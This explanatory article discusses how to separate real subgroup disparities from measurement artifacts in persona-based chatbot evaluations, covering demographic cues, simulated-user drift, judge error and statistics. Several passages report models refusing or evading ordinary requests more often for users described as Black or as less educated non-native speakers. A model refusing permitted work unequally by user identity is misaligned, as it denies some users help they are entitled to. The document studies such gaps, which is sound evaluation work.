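# Telling real subgroup disparities from measurement artifacts in persona-based AI evaluations

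## What persona-based evaluations compare and where a gap can come from

A persona-based evaluation presents a chatbot with made-up users of different backgrounds and compares its responses to them. Researchers use these tests to look for unequal treatment by race, gender, age, education or nationality because real chat logs rarely include reliable information about the user. For example, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when a short biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography.

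A result like that reflects a chain of parts that includes the chatbot, though it is natural to read it as a fact about the chatbot alone.

### The steps of a test

A persona-based evaluation starts with a persona, a description of a made-up user. The tester turns the persona into a cue, which is text that signals the user's group, such as a name, a stated label, a dialect or an earlier chat. In a fixed-prompt test, the tester attaches the cue to a prewritten question, so every group asks the same thing. In a simulated-user test, a second language model receives the persona and writes that user's messages turn by turn. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person or a simple keyword filter, scores the tested model's responses. The subgroup gap is the average score of the group under comparison (the focal group) minus that of the baseline group (the reference group).

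VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) has nearly all of these parts. The company Spring Health created it to test how chatbots handle users who may be at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version with ten personas, written by clinicians who set each one's demographic characteristics, communication style and level of suicide risk. A language model plays each persona in five separate conversations with the tested model, 50 in all, because the same input can produce different outputs. A judge model rates every conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it asked about them directly. Each rating is best practice, missed opportunity, actively damaging or not relevant. The output is a table with the share of conversations at each rating.

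That table covers all personas together. Measuring a subgroup gap would require splitting the results, and with only ten personas, the subgroups can easily differ in other ways. Suppose five are women and five are men, and the tested model follows best practice in 60% of conversations with high-risk users and 80% with low-risk users, regardless of gender. If three of the women but only two of the men are high-risk, the model averages 68% for the women and 72% for the men, a four-point gap that comes entirely from the difference in risk levels.

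The developers, Belli and colleagues, acknowledged that ten personas cannot reflect the full range of people who seek mental-health support from chatbots, that they had deliberately left out young people, and that they had not varied every characteristic that might matter. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the ten-persona version against clinicians and added that the number of personas limits how far the results generalize.

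The current version has 100 personas. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERA-MH* that clinicians fixed the share of each risk level (30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none), and the team assigned the other characteristics at random within each level. An imbalance like the one above can now arise only by chance. But the new personas have no race category, and the model that plays the user is not given the persona's name, because the developers worried that it would act out a stereotype. VERA-MH therefore cannot currently measure a race gap.

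### Four set-ups that share a name

Researchers use "persona" for several different setups, and a result from one is weak evidence about the others. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) distinguishes three of the four below. The fourth is simulated users, as in VERA-MH.

- The prompt is about an identity group. The tester asks, for instance, whether a Christian or a Muslim is the likelier bomber, and looks for a stereotype in the answer. Vijjini and colleagues call a fault here subject bias.
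- The tested model adopts the persona itself, as when a user tells it to talk like a Muslim. They call a fault here persona bias.
- The tested model receives a profile of its user, such as "I am Muslim", and then an ordinary question. They call a fault here personalization bias.
- A second model plays the user and holds a conversation with the tested model.

Only the user profile and the simulated user are relevant to how a chatbot treats its users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls this first-person fairness and contrasts it with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system ranks or judges, such as job applicants. A chatbot could screen résumés fairly and still give some users worse help writing their own.

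A single test can also mix the set-ups. Vijjini and colleagues gave models a user profile and then asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Who am I?". When the profile read "My identity is" followed by the group, the models took the user's identity as their own at a rate of 92.3%. When it read "You are a helpful assistant. I am" followed by the group, the rate was zero. With the first wording, a test of how a model treats disabled users would partly measure how the model impersonates a disabled user.

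### The label effect and the total gap

Tests about users can measure two different things. The label effect is the change in the response when only the group label changes. The total gap is how much worse the AI treats real users from the group, given their wording, their topics and everything else they bring to the conversation.

The label effect is the easier of the two to isolate. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community and put each to three open-weight models, once alone and once with each of 16 short user biographies that varied race, gender and body mass index (BMI). On a safety scale from 0 to 100, responses to low-BMI users scored about 15 points higher than responses to high-BMI users in two of the models, and 25 points higher in the third. Gaps by race and gender were mostly under five points. Because the questions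 were the same for every biography, these gaps can't come from one group asking riskier questions.

A test that gives every persona the same text is poorly suited to measuring the total gap, because it deliberately removes differences in what people ask and how they write. Bassignana and Cercas Curry (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 people and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to language models. People of different socioeconomic status used the models for different tasks and topics, and those of lower status used more concrete language and more often included a "hello" or a "thank you". Such differences may matter a good deal. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that changing gender and style in descriptions of patients affected the treatment advice of language models more than that of human annotators.

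Eloundou and colleagues replay prompts from ChatGPT users under different first names. They acknowledge that swapping names cannot detect biases that come from writing style or choice of topic. A tester also cannot replay a whole chat under a new name, because the user might have written something else next if the chatbot's first response had been different.

The effect of a demographic label and the effect of wording can support different conclusions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B complete 2,219 prompts drawn from Wikipedia text on gender, race, religion and politics. Changing "White" to "Black" in a stated profile raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. When the profile was removed and the request was written in African American Vernacular English, the difference from standard English was 0.6 points. The dialect figure doesn't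 capture the total gap either, because the researchers wrote the dialect themselves, used it only in the one-line instruction and kept the topics the same. Still, a claim that Black users of this model meet more refusals depends on how often they state their race, which the 7.5-point figure does not measure.

### What the scores stand for

Both questions concern how well a model treats its users, which nobody can observe directly. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, call such a property a latent trait and infer it from several scores. Say that a chatbot reaches best practice on four of VERA-MH's five dimensions in one conversation and on two in another. The trait is the safety of the chatbot's conduct, and the scores are only evidence of it. If the user in the lower-scoring conversation hinted at suicide and the other user mentioned it outright, the chatbot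 may have been equally careful in both. Differential item functioning (DIF), covered in a later section, occurs when an item gives different results for two groups at the same level of the trait.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the property it is supposed to capture. In the dialect study, for example, Haq and Saldías counted any response that failed to complete the prompt as a refusal. Of 1,743 such responses, 38 were outright blocks on policy grounds and 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. This count measures failed completions well, since a manual check of 504 responses found no compliant response flagged by mistake, but it is a much less reliable measure of safety filtering. Haq and Saldías attribute the evasions to guardrails that a stated identity sets off, but a model that had misunderstood the task would also ask for the rest of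 the sentence.

Later sections use two statistical units, odds and logits. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A refusal rate of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one refusal for every four answers. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in percentage points can be a large change in behavior. A two-point rise in the refusal rate is 0.08 logits from 50% to 52%, but 1.12 logits from 1% to 3%.

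Adding to a logit multiplies the odds. In the statistical model that Haq and Saldías fitted to the refusals, removing the stated profile changed the logit by −4.17, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 0.0155. If a prompt had a 20% chance of refusal with a profile, removing the profile would lower the odds from 0.25 to about 0.004, and the chance of refusal to about 0.4%.

### The gap as a sum

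With the parts of the test laid out, the observed gap can be written as a sum:

observed gap = model behavior + cue effects + simulated-user effects + item mix + judge error + chance

Model behavior is the gap that would remain if the cue represented its group fairly, the simulated user were faithful, both groups brought comparable items, the judge made no errors and the tester could repeat the test indefinitely. The other terms can add to the measured gap or subtract from it. A focal group might score eight points worse because the model contributes three points, the cue one, the simulated user two, the items one and the judge two, while chance subtracts one. Or the model might treat the group four points worse while the judge scores it four points too high, and the report would show no gap. If the judge scored the group six points too high, the report would show a two-point gap in the group's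 favor.

Cue effects arise because a model can respond differently to two cues for the same group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), a study with 14.8 million prompts, reports that the size and direction of group differences varied with the cue.

Simulated-user effects arise when the model playing the user departs from its persona more for one group than for another. Departures were common in the ten-persona version of VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues found that clinicians' ratings of the user's suicide risk matched the level specified in the prompt 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatches were too low. Ratings of how openly the user disclosed distress matched only 36.5% of the time. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of AI agents on retail tasks, changing the model that played the customer moved the agents' success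 rates by up to nine percentage points. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models answering surveys as personas added a small gender effect that was absent from the human data. Fixed prompts eliminate simulated-user effects. Wang and colleagues kept to single questions partly for that reason, after simulated users in their pilots steered conversations away from what the original question asked.

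Item mix is the part of a gap that comes from giving the groups different prompts or scenarios, like the extra high-risk woman in the example above. It is always an error when measuring a label effect, but a difference in topics belongs in a total gap as long as it matches what real users in each group ask.

Judge error changes the gap only to the extent that it differs between groups. An early VERA-MH judge was more lenient than clinicians, but if a judge adds five points to every conversation, the difference between two group averages stays the same. So overall agreement with experts is limited reassurance. Bentley and colleagues report agreement of 0.81 between judge and clinicians, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They broke that figure down by chatbot, suicide risk, disclosure and realism, but not by demographic group. In the eating-disorder study, the judge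 read the user's biography along with the response, but the clinician who checked the judge rated only responses to questions without biographies. That check did not test whether the judge would score the same response differently under a different biography.

Chance alone can produce a gap, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt from the same named user. Eloundou and colleagues therefore count both the response pairs that fit a harmful stereotype and those that reverse it, and report the difference.

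A single run of a test gives the total gap but not the individual terms, and the terms can interact, so that the size of one depends on another. A dialect, for example, may change both what the tested model writes and how the judge scores it. In particular, a persona's effect on the tested model's behavior can depend on the test items. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports no refusals from GPT-4 or LLaMA across eight identity groups, on 30 prompts each that asked for benign career advice. Those prompts could not have exposed any refusal gap on sensitive topics. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs for random English prompts, but in more than 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. If a label raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on political prompts and has no effect on career advice, the model will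 show a five-point gap on a test split evenly between the two, but a one-point gap if only a tenth of the prompts are political and the rest are career advice.

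## How the group is signalled: names, labels, dialect and chat history

Many studies signal each group with only one type of cue, such as a first name, and describe the result as how the model treats that group. This is accurate only if other types of cue, such as a stated label or a dialect, would have produced roughly the same result, and often they would not.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

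Psychometricians check whether several measures capture the same thing using a standard method that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out in 1959. Measures of one trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should give different results even when the method is the same (discriminant validity). For cues, this means that a Black-associated name should change a model's answers in a similar way to the label "Black" and in a different way from a White-associated name.

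Both checks start from a baseline. The tester puts each prompt to the model without any cue and records the average answer, then adds a cue and records the average again. The difference is that prompt's shift:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

Each cue yields a list of shifts, one per prompt. The tester checks convergent validity by correlating the lists for two cues to the same group, and discriminant validity by correlating the lists for two groups under the same type of cue. A correlation of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together across prompts, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

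Subtracting the baseline can reverse the correlation between two cues. Suppose a model at baseline tells users to see a doctor 10%, 50% and 90% of the time on three prompts. One cue changes these rates to 15%, 50% and 85%, and another changes them to 5%, 50% and 95%. The raw rates for the two cues correlate perfectly, because the third prompt describes worse symptoms than the first under any cue. The shifts from baseline are +5, 0 and −5 points for the first cue and −5, 0 and +5 for the second, so their correlation is −1.

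Neither check measures unequal treatment directly. If every prompt's shift were three points higher for Black names than for White names, the two lists of shifts would correlate perfectly despite the gap. Poor discriminant validity can occur even when the cues are sound, because a model will respond identically to two groups' cues if it treats the groups identically or doesn't register the cues. Poor convergent validity is stronger evidence of a flawed cue. If two cues for one group have unrelated effects, at least one of them is changing the answers through something other than the group.

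### Four cues, three models

Manuel Tonneau, Neil Sehgal and colleagues ran both checks in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, the study with 14.8 million prompts. They began with 501 prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment is illegal. They recombined symptoms, jobs and cities to expand these to 14,440 prompts answerable with yes, no or a dollar figure. The right answer never depended on race or gender, so they could count a gap between groups as bias.

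They then added four types of cue. The researchers took names from three published lists and put them in a memory note, like those that some chatbots keep about their users. Labels used the same format. For dialect, a language model translated the prompts into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and a native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two. For chat history, the researchers placed real conversations by Black and White Americans before the question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

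The form of the cue mattered more than the group it stood for. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between the Black and White versions of the same cue, but at only about 0.66 between different cues for the same race. The three name lists had few names in common, yet their shifts correlated at 0.99. Names and labels correlated with each other at 0.84. Chat histories correlated with the other types of cue at about 0.7, and dialect did so at 0.49.

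Some of the 0.98 comes from the format. Black and White names appear in the same memory note, so a model that reacts to the note itself will shift the same way for both. Both averages are probably also a little high, because the same baseline is subtracted from every list and random error in it pushes all the lists in the same direction. That error cannot explain why one figure is so much higher than the other.

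Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue and each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, meaning that the model said yes to Black users about 4% less often than to White users with one cue and about 2% more often with another. GPT-5.2's results varied far less between repeated runs than between cues. Across all nine combinations, the direction of the race gap under a single cue differed from the direction under the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases. For the gender gap, the figure was 22.6%.

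These counts somewhat overstate the instability. All the race ratios lay between 0.92 and 1.08, and some of the reversals are differences between a gap and no gap, as with Llama's ratios for legal advice, which ran from 0.950 to 1.000. When a true gap is close to zero, its direction means little, and different cues will often give different directions. Still, an auditor using one cue would report a 5% disadvantage for Black users in Llama's legal advice, while an auditor using another would report equal treatment.

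### Whether the model noticed the group

Names and chat histories mostly produced ratios close to 1. This could mean that the models treat Black and White users alike, or that they did not infer the user's race from the cue. Tonneau and colleagues checked the second possibility by showing each model the same prompts and asking for the user's race, with Black, White and Unknown as the options. The table gives the share of Black-cued prompts for which the model answered Black.

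| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | 0% |
| Chat history (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0.2% | 0% |

Llama also predicted White for nearly every prompt without a cue. Comparing names in Llama therefore mostly compares two sets of users whom it classifies as White. Suppose the model answers yes to Black users five percentage points more often, but only when it infers their race. At a recognition rate of 5%, the names would show a gap of 0.25 points.

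Some evidence suggests that recognition matters in this way. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted each answer from the race in the cue, the race the model inferred, and the reading level of the text. Inferred race had a significant effect in seven of the nine combinations, and in all seven its effect was larger than that of cued race. In Llama's healthcare advice, prompts the model attributed to a Black user got a yes 5.0 points more often than prompts it attributed to a White user, while the race in the cue made a difference of 0.4 points.

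But recognition cannot fully explain the dialect gaps. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet it had the largest gaps of the three models, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. The wording changed its answers even though the check detected no recognition.

Asking the model to guess the user's group is a crude check. A model that puts the chance of a Black user at 40% and of a White user at 60% will answer White, but the 40% may still affect its advice. OLMo 2 also missed the group in about a third of the prompts that stated it, so some of its misses must be failures at the guessing task. With those reservations, when a model rarely recognises the group from names, a zero gap is good evidence about how it treats people with those names but weak evidence about how it treats people it knows to be Black.

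### Reading level and topic

If OLMo 2 was not responding to race in the dialect prompts, it may have been responding to another feature of the text, such as reading level. Tonneau and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs. Prompts without a cue averaged grade 6.1. AAVE lowered the grade by 0.7, names and labels raised it by 1.1 to 1.6, and chat histories raised it by about five.

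Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations, with cued and inferred race held constant. In Llama's healthcare advice, each additional grade was associated with a 1.2-point drop in yes answers. At that rate, the five-grade increase from a chat history would be associated with a drop of about six points, which is larger than the effect of inferred race. The direction differed between models. In OLMo 2's legal advice, each additional grade was associated with a 3.7-point rise in yes answers.

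Whether this distorts a race gap depends on the design. With names and labels, both groups get text of nearly the same difficulty, so the effect largely cancels when the tester subtracts one group's average from the other's. The dialect comparison had no White counterpart to AAVE. The researchers used the original standard English instead, because a distinctively White dialect would also have signalled region or class. The measured race gap therefore includes the effects of everything the translation changed, including grammar, informality and spelling.

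Reading level probably stands in for several features at once. The prompts with chat histories were four to seven times as long as those without a cue, and much more positive in tone. The regression also left most of the variation unexplained. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) followed up the readability result by adding the topic and emotion of the earlier conversation, and found that topic was an important predictor of the advice. People from different groups tend to raise different topics, so a gap in advice between groups signalled by chat history may be a response to the topic of the earlier conversation.

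### A second comparison of cues

In another large comparison, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) put 1,666 questions to seven models under ten personas, each defined by a gender, a race or an age group. They tested six cues. Four gave a name or a label, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a chat) or in the user's own message. The other two used a chat history, written either by a real person or by a language model. Across all questions, the correlations between cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, which at first seems to contradict the 0.66.

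Most of the disagreement comes from what each team correlated. Weeber and colleagues correlated the raw results without subtracting a baseline, so questions that get a yes under every cue raise the correlation, as in the doctor example above. Their highest correlations, all above 0.98, were for salary advice, where the job largely determines the answer under any cue.

The gaps they found between personas depended on the cue. They tested 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between personas in one of the 24, a label in the user's message in 20, and a real chat history in nine. Another cue produced exactly the same set of differences in only two of those nine. In two tasks, judging who is at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues, the direction of the Black–White gap also depended on the cue.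 Chat histories tended to give higher scores to Black personas, while labels gave higher scores to White ones.

The two studies agree on the points that matter most for an audit: stated labels produce larger gaps than names, names and labels resemble each other more than either resembles chat history, and the direction of a gap can depend on the cue. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts about other people. In its test, models chose between individuals in moral dilemmas, and most showed less net bias toward or against a group when names replaced labels.

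Poor recognition of names is one explanation for the difference. Weeber and colleagues suggest another, that a model may read an unprompted "I am a Black woman" as a request to take the fact into account. If so, a label test partly measures how the model handles an apparent instruction. They found that labels had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, which fits this explanation. But they note that the user's message also comes later in the conversation, which may explain the result, and they cite an earlier study that found more bias from the system prompt.

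Their results for chat history also need caution. They used five conversations per persona and did not control the topics, so a difference between two groups could come from what those ten chats happened to be about. The histories written by a language model also reflect how that model represents each group's way of talking, which is a problem with simulated users too.

### Identical prompts with one word changed

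A tester who states the group as a label can change it and leave every other word alone, as Haq and Saldías did in their study of Wikipedia prompts. Gemma failed to complete 637 of 2,201 prompts (28.9%) when the profile described the user as Black, 455 (20.7%) when it described the user as White, and 414 (18.8%) when it described the user as Singaporean. Without any profile, Gemma failed to complete 100 (4.5%).

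Most of the increase over the baseline comes from having a profile at all. Adding the White profile raised failures by 16 points, and changing "White" to "Black" raised them by another eight. The 16-point increase is hard to interpret, because every profile also said that the user was a male sales executive and added "I need help with this". The eight-point increase is much easier to interpret, because only one word differs. It applies only to Gemma, because the other model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, refused nothing.

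The gap for Singaporean users also changes direction with the cue. With the Singaporean label, the models' completions were slightly less similar to the original Wikipedia text than with the White label. With an instruction in Singlish, the English dialect of Singapore, they were slightly more similar than with one in standard English.

### Prompts chosen by their outcome

Haq and Saldías also wanted to show that the user's identity, not the topic, set off the refusals. They picked out 706 prompts that Gemma completed in at least one of the six conditions (three profiles, two dialects and the plain control) and failed to complete in at least one other. On these prompts, the difference between the Black and White labels was highly significant.

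By themselves, mixed results are weak evidence of a subgroup disparity. A model that ignored the user and randomly refused 10% of the time would give mixed results on 47% of prompts if it tried each one six times. A prompt that fails with every profile but succeeds without one also gives mixed results, regardless of which races the profiles name.

The direction of the disagreements is much better evidence. Across the full set, Gemma refused 182 more prompts under the Black label than under the White label. It refused only 18 prompts in the Singlish condition, so at most 18 can have failed in all six conditions. Nearly all of the 637 refusals under the Black label must therefore be in the mixed subset, which leaves fewer than 90 prompts that can have failed under the White label and succeeded under the Black one. Even if the number were close to 90, about 270 prompts would have failed under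 the Black label and succeeded under the White one. Chance alone would split such disagreements roughly evenly, so the label very probably did affect Gemma's responses to these prompts.

The subset is no guide to the size of the effect. Every prompt left out of it had the same result in all six conditions, and so contributed nothing to the gap. All 182 extra refusals stay in the subset while the number of prompts falls from 2,201 to 706:

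- all prompts: 182 / 2,201 = 8.3 percentage points
- mixed prompts only: 182 / 706 = 25.8 percentage points

The gap has tripled with no change in the model's behavior, because the selection removed the prompts on which the model treated the two users alike. A tester who wants to focus on borderline prompts can identify them in separate runs without labels, then measure the gap on new responses. This would give a fair estimate for borderline prompts, but not for the whole test.

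The odds ratios in this study differ in a similar way. In the raw counts, the Black label multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.6 relative to the White label. Haq and Saldías estimate a factor of 4.2 using a statistical model that gives each prompt its own baseline, so the larger figure describes the change for a given prompt. According to the same statistical model, Gemma almost always completes or almost always refuses most prompts, so even a fourfold change in the odds rarely alters the result for them. For example, a prompt with a 0.1% chance of refusal would go to about 0.4%.

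### What else a name signals

Names seem a more natural cue than labels, but they also signal more than race. Economists and sociologists encountered this problem in audit studies, which send out matching applications under different names. In the best-known one, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

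Employers might have been reacting to class as well as race. In 2017 the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to see a name as Black if it was more common among the children of less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn, than among those of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen. Charles Crabtree and colleagues concluded in 2022 that racially distinctive names signal both race and social class. A tester who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also signal lower class. Tonneau and colleagues used the 50 names most strongly associated with each group on each list, so their test may have this problem.

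Their lists also differ in the ages they suggest. One has Bessie, Hattie and Ernestine among its Black women, names that were most popular a century ago, and Cami and Kristyn among its White women. The White men on the same list include Shlomo, Mordechai and Evangelos, names that suggest a religion or a family origin. Weeber and colleagues found that models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and told them to seek medical attention over ten points more often, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. The hint of age in a first name may therefore have little effect.

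Choosing names more carefully removes some of the confounding. Weeber and colleagues chose names from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, gender and age. They accepted a name for a group only if at least 90% of the people who had it belonged to that group, and they controlled for the other two attributes but not for class. They found no suitable names for non-binary users, so they used unisex names, which do not signal that a person is non-binary. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that the most common surnames may represent only a narrow part of a group, and that models can interpret surnames in unintended ways.

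### Cues that deployed systems receive

A name can signal class and age as well as race, but this confounding doesn't make a gap in advice any less real. If a chatbot has access to its users' names and gives worse advice to a user called Tyrone, he gets worse advice whichever of these the model responded to. The confound matters for explaining the gap and for predicting whether it affects others, such as a Black user called Michael.

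The same argument can justify other cues that seem artificial. Few people announce their race before asking a question, but Haq and Saldías point out that a chatbot with memory could store an identity the user mentioned once and carry it into every later chat. Weeber and colleagues give the most weight to real chat histories, because a model has one from the user's second message onward.

How much a cue contributes to the gap between real groups then depends on how common it is. Suppose stating a race widens the refusal gap by eight points in chats that include it and has no effect on other chats. If 5% of the chats in each group state a race, the label adds 0.4 points to the overall gap, and if half of them do, it adds four. None of the three comparisons measured these shares. A pooled average would weight each cue by how many prompts the tester happened to write with it, so Tonneau and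 colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, along with the range.

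## What changes when a language model plays the user

With a fixed prompt, a persona can affect the score only by changing how the tested model responds. When a language model writes the user's messages, the persona also changes those messages, and these changes may account for part of a subgroup gap.

### Traits the persona leaves open

A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" fits millions of people with different incomes, health and temperaments. The model that plays him has to write specific messages, so it fills in these unspecified traits from the rest of the conversation. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, show that it may fill them in differently in each condition of an experiment. They use the term "user drift" for when two simulated users start with the same persona but turn into different people.

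In one example, two health-coaching chatbots each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. To keep the conversation coherent, the model playing the clients may write the first coach's client as a serious athlete and the second's as less active. If the second client reports more satisfaction, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

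Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose the two kinds of client would rate the coaches as follows, out of 10:

| | Serious athlete | Less active client |
|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 8 | 5 |
| General coach | 6 | 7 |

Suppose a technical coach averages 8 with athletes and 5 with other clients, while a general coach averages 6 with athletes and 7 with others. A real trial assigns clients at random, so both coaches get about the same mix. If half the clients are athletes, each coach averages 6.5. But suppose that in the simulation 80% of the technical coach's clients end up as athletes, and only 20% of the general coach's clients do. The technical coach then averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 and the general coach 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.8. The technical coach looks 0.6 points better only because the two coaches have different mixes of clients.

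In symbols, let L be the traits the persona states, x a complete set of traits, a the condition (here, the coach) and Y the response. The average response is then:

- real trial: Σ E[Y | a, x] · P(x | L), summed over all x
- simulation: Σ E[Y | a, x] · P(x | a, L), summed over all x

The only difference is the a in the last term. In a real trial, the population is fixed before anyone meets a coach, while in the simulation the coach helps determine who the client is. Lin and colleagues show that the observed effect equals the true effect plus a selection bias, which can be positive or negative. Drift can therefore hide a real effect or create a false one.

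They trace the problem to the training data. People ordinarily choose their circumstances, and athletes are more likely to seek out a technical coach, so having one is evidence that a client is an athlete. Random assignment removes that link in a real trial, but the model still completes the conversation as if it held. George Gui and Olivier Toubia had described the same problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). They simulated shoppers who did not know what the experiment was varying, and found that changing the treatment also changed things that should have stayed constant. The resulting demand curves were implausible compared with those from an experiment with real people.

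### Negative control outcomes

A tester cannot list every trait a model has filled in, but can ask simulated users about a few traits that the experimental condition could not have changed. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. For example, hearing a book praised does not change a reader's race or citizenship. If simulated users who heard praise are more often White than those who heard criticism, the model has simulated different people in the two conditions.

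Lin and colleagues put each control question in its own branch of the conversation, so that answering one could not influence another or the main outcome. They then measured how far the answers differed between conditions with the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TVD = ½ Σ |share in condition 1 − share in condition 0|

Suppose 50% of simulated users call themselves Democrats, 30% Republicans and 20% independents after hearing praise, and the shares are 35%, 40% and 25% after hearing criticism. The differences are 15, 10 and 5 points, and the total variation distance (TVD) is half their sum, or 0.15. This means 15% of the answers in one condition would have to change for the two distributions to match. TVD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

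Sampling error alone raises the average measured total variation distance (TVD) above zero, even when the two conditions don't differ. For a yes-or-no question with a true 50% rate in both conditions, the average TVD is about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with five. A tester can estimate the TVD due to sampling error by running the same condition twice and comparing the two runs.

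The check also depends on choosing a control that the condition cannot affect in a real person and that is related to the traits that might drift. In a test with book recommendations, some models' answers to demographic questions barely changed even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers adjusted the personas, so those questions probably missed the relevant drift. Asking whether the user had heard of the book before was closer to the topic, but the conversation itself may have affected the answers. Several controls in the survey test were opinions on issues such as gun violence and terrorism. Party and race are safer controls, because a real person might adjust those opinions a little after reading a persuasive statement about border security.

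### Fixing more traits

Lin and colleagues tested six models for drift in two kinds of experiment. In the survey experiment, 100 personas defined only by age and sex read a statement that border security should be either a high or a low priority, then rated how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the recommendation experiments, the persona talked for several turns with a chatbot that was told to be positive or negative about a certain book or film, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The researchers ran 30 trials per persona for five of the models. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they ran five trials per persona with ten personas, so its results are much noisier.

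Before any repair, the control answers differed substantially between conditions in most combinations of model and experiment. With films, the only exceptions were Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest and oldest models. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring a coherent person from context. But those two models were also the worst at recalling their own persona after a conversation about books, so a low TVD does not show that a model is playing its user well. Small models also do not always drift less, since Gemma 3 4B drifted the most of any model in the survey.

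The repair is to state more of the traits that the model would otherwise fill in:

1. Run both conditions, and afterwards ask each simulated user about some further trait, such as religion.
2. Pick one of the answers at random, with both conditions equally likely to supply it.
3. Add it to the persona, so that users in both conditions now share the trait.
4. Start again with fresh conversations, and repeat until the TVD is low enough.

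Lin and colleagues added two traits per round. They began with region, income, education, marital status and religion, then moved to 20 questions written for the experiment, such as whether the user worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. The TVD had fallen by the end of the survey experiment. With books and films, it fell for many models but stayed roughly flat for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates. A settled estimate can still be biased, because traits nobody asked about may differ.

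The drift depended on the order in which traits were added. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Adding religion tended to reduce it, and the targeted questions reduced it further. Partial adjustment in statistics can have a similar effect. If one unspecified trait biases an estimate by +4 points and another by −3, the total bias is +1, and specifying only the second trait raises it to +4.

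This complicates subgroup tests, because testers usually put the traits that raised the drift in their personas. Lin and colleagues accept that a persona often needs these traits to represent a population, but they recommend also adding traits related to the task and checking the controls after every addition.

### When the group label is the condition

In those experiments the condition was something that happened to the user, so any change in the user's race or income was an error. In a subgroup test the condition is the group label itself. Changing "White" to "Black" in a persona may also change the income, education or region that the model fills in, and real groups differ in these ways too. Whether such a shift is an artifact depends on what the tester wants to measure.

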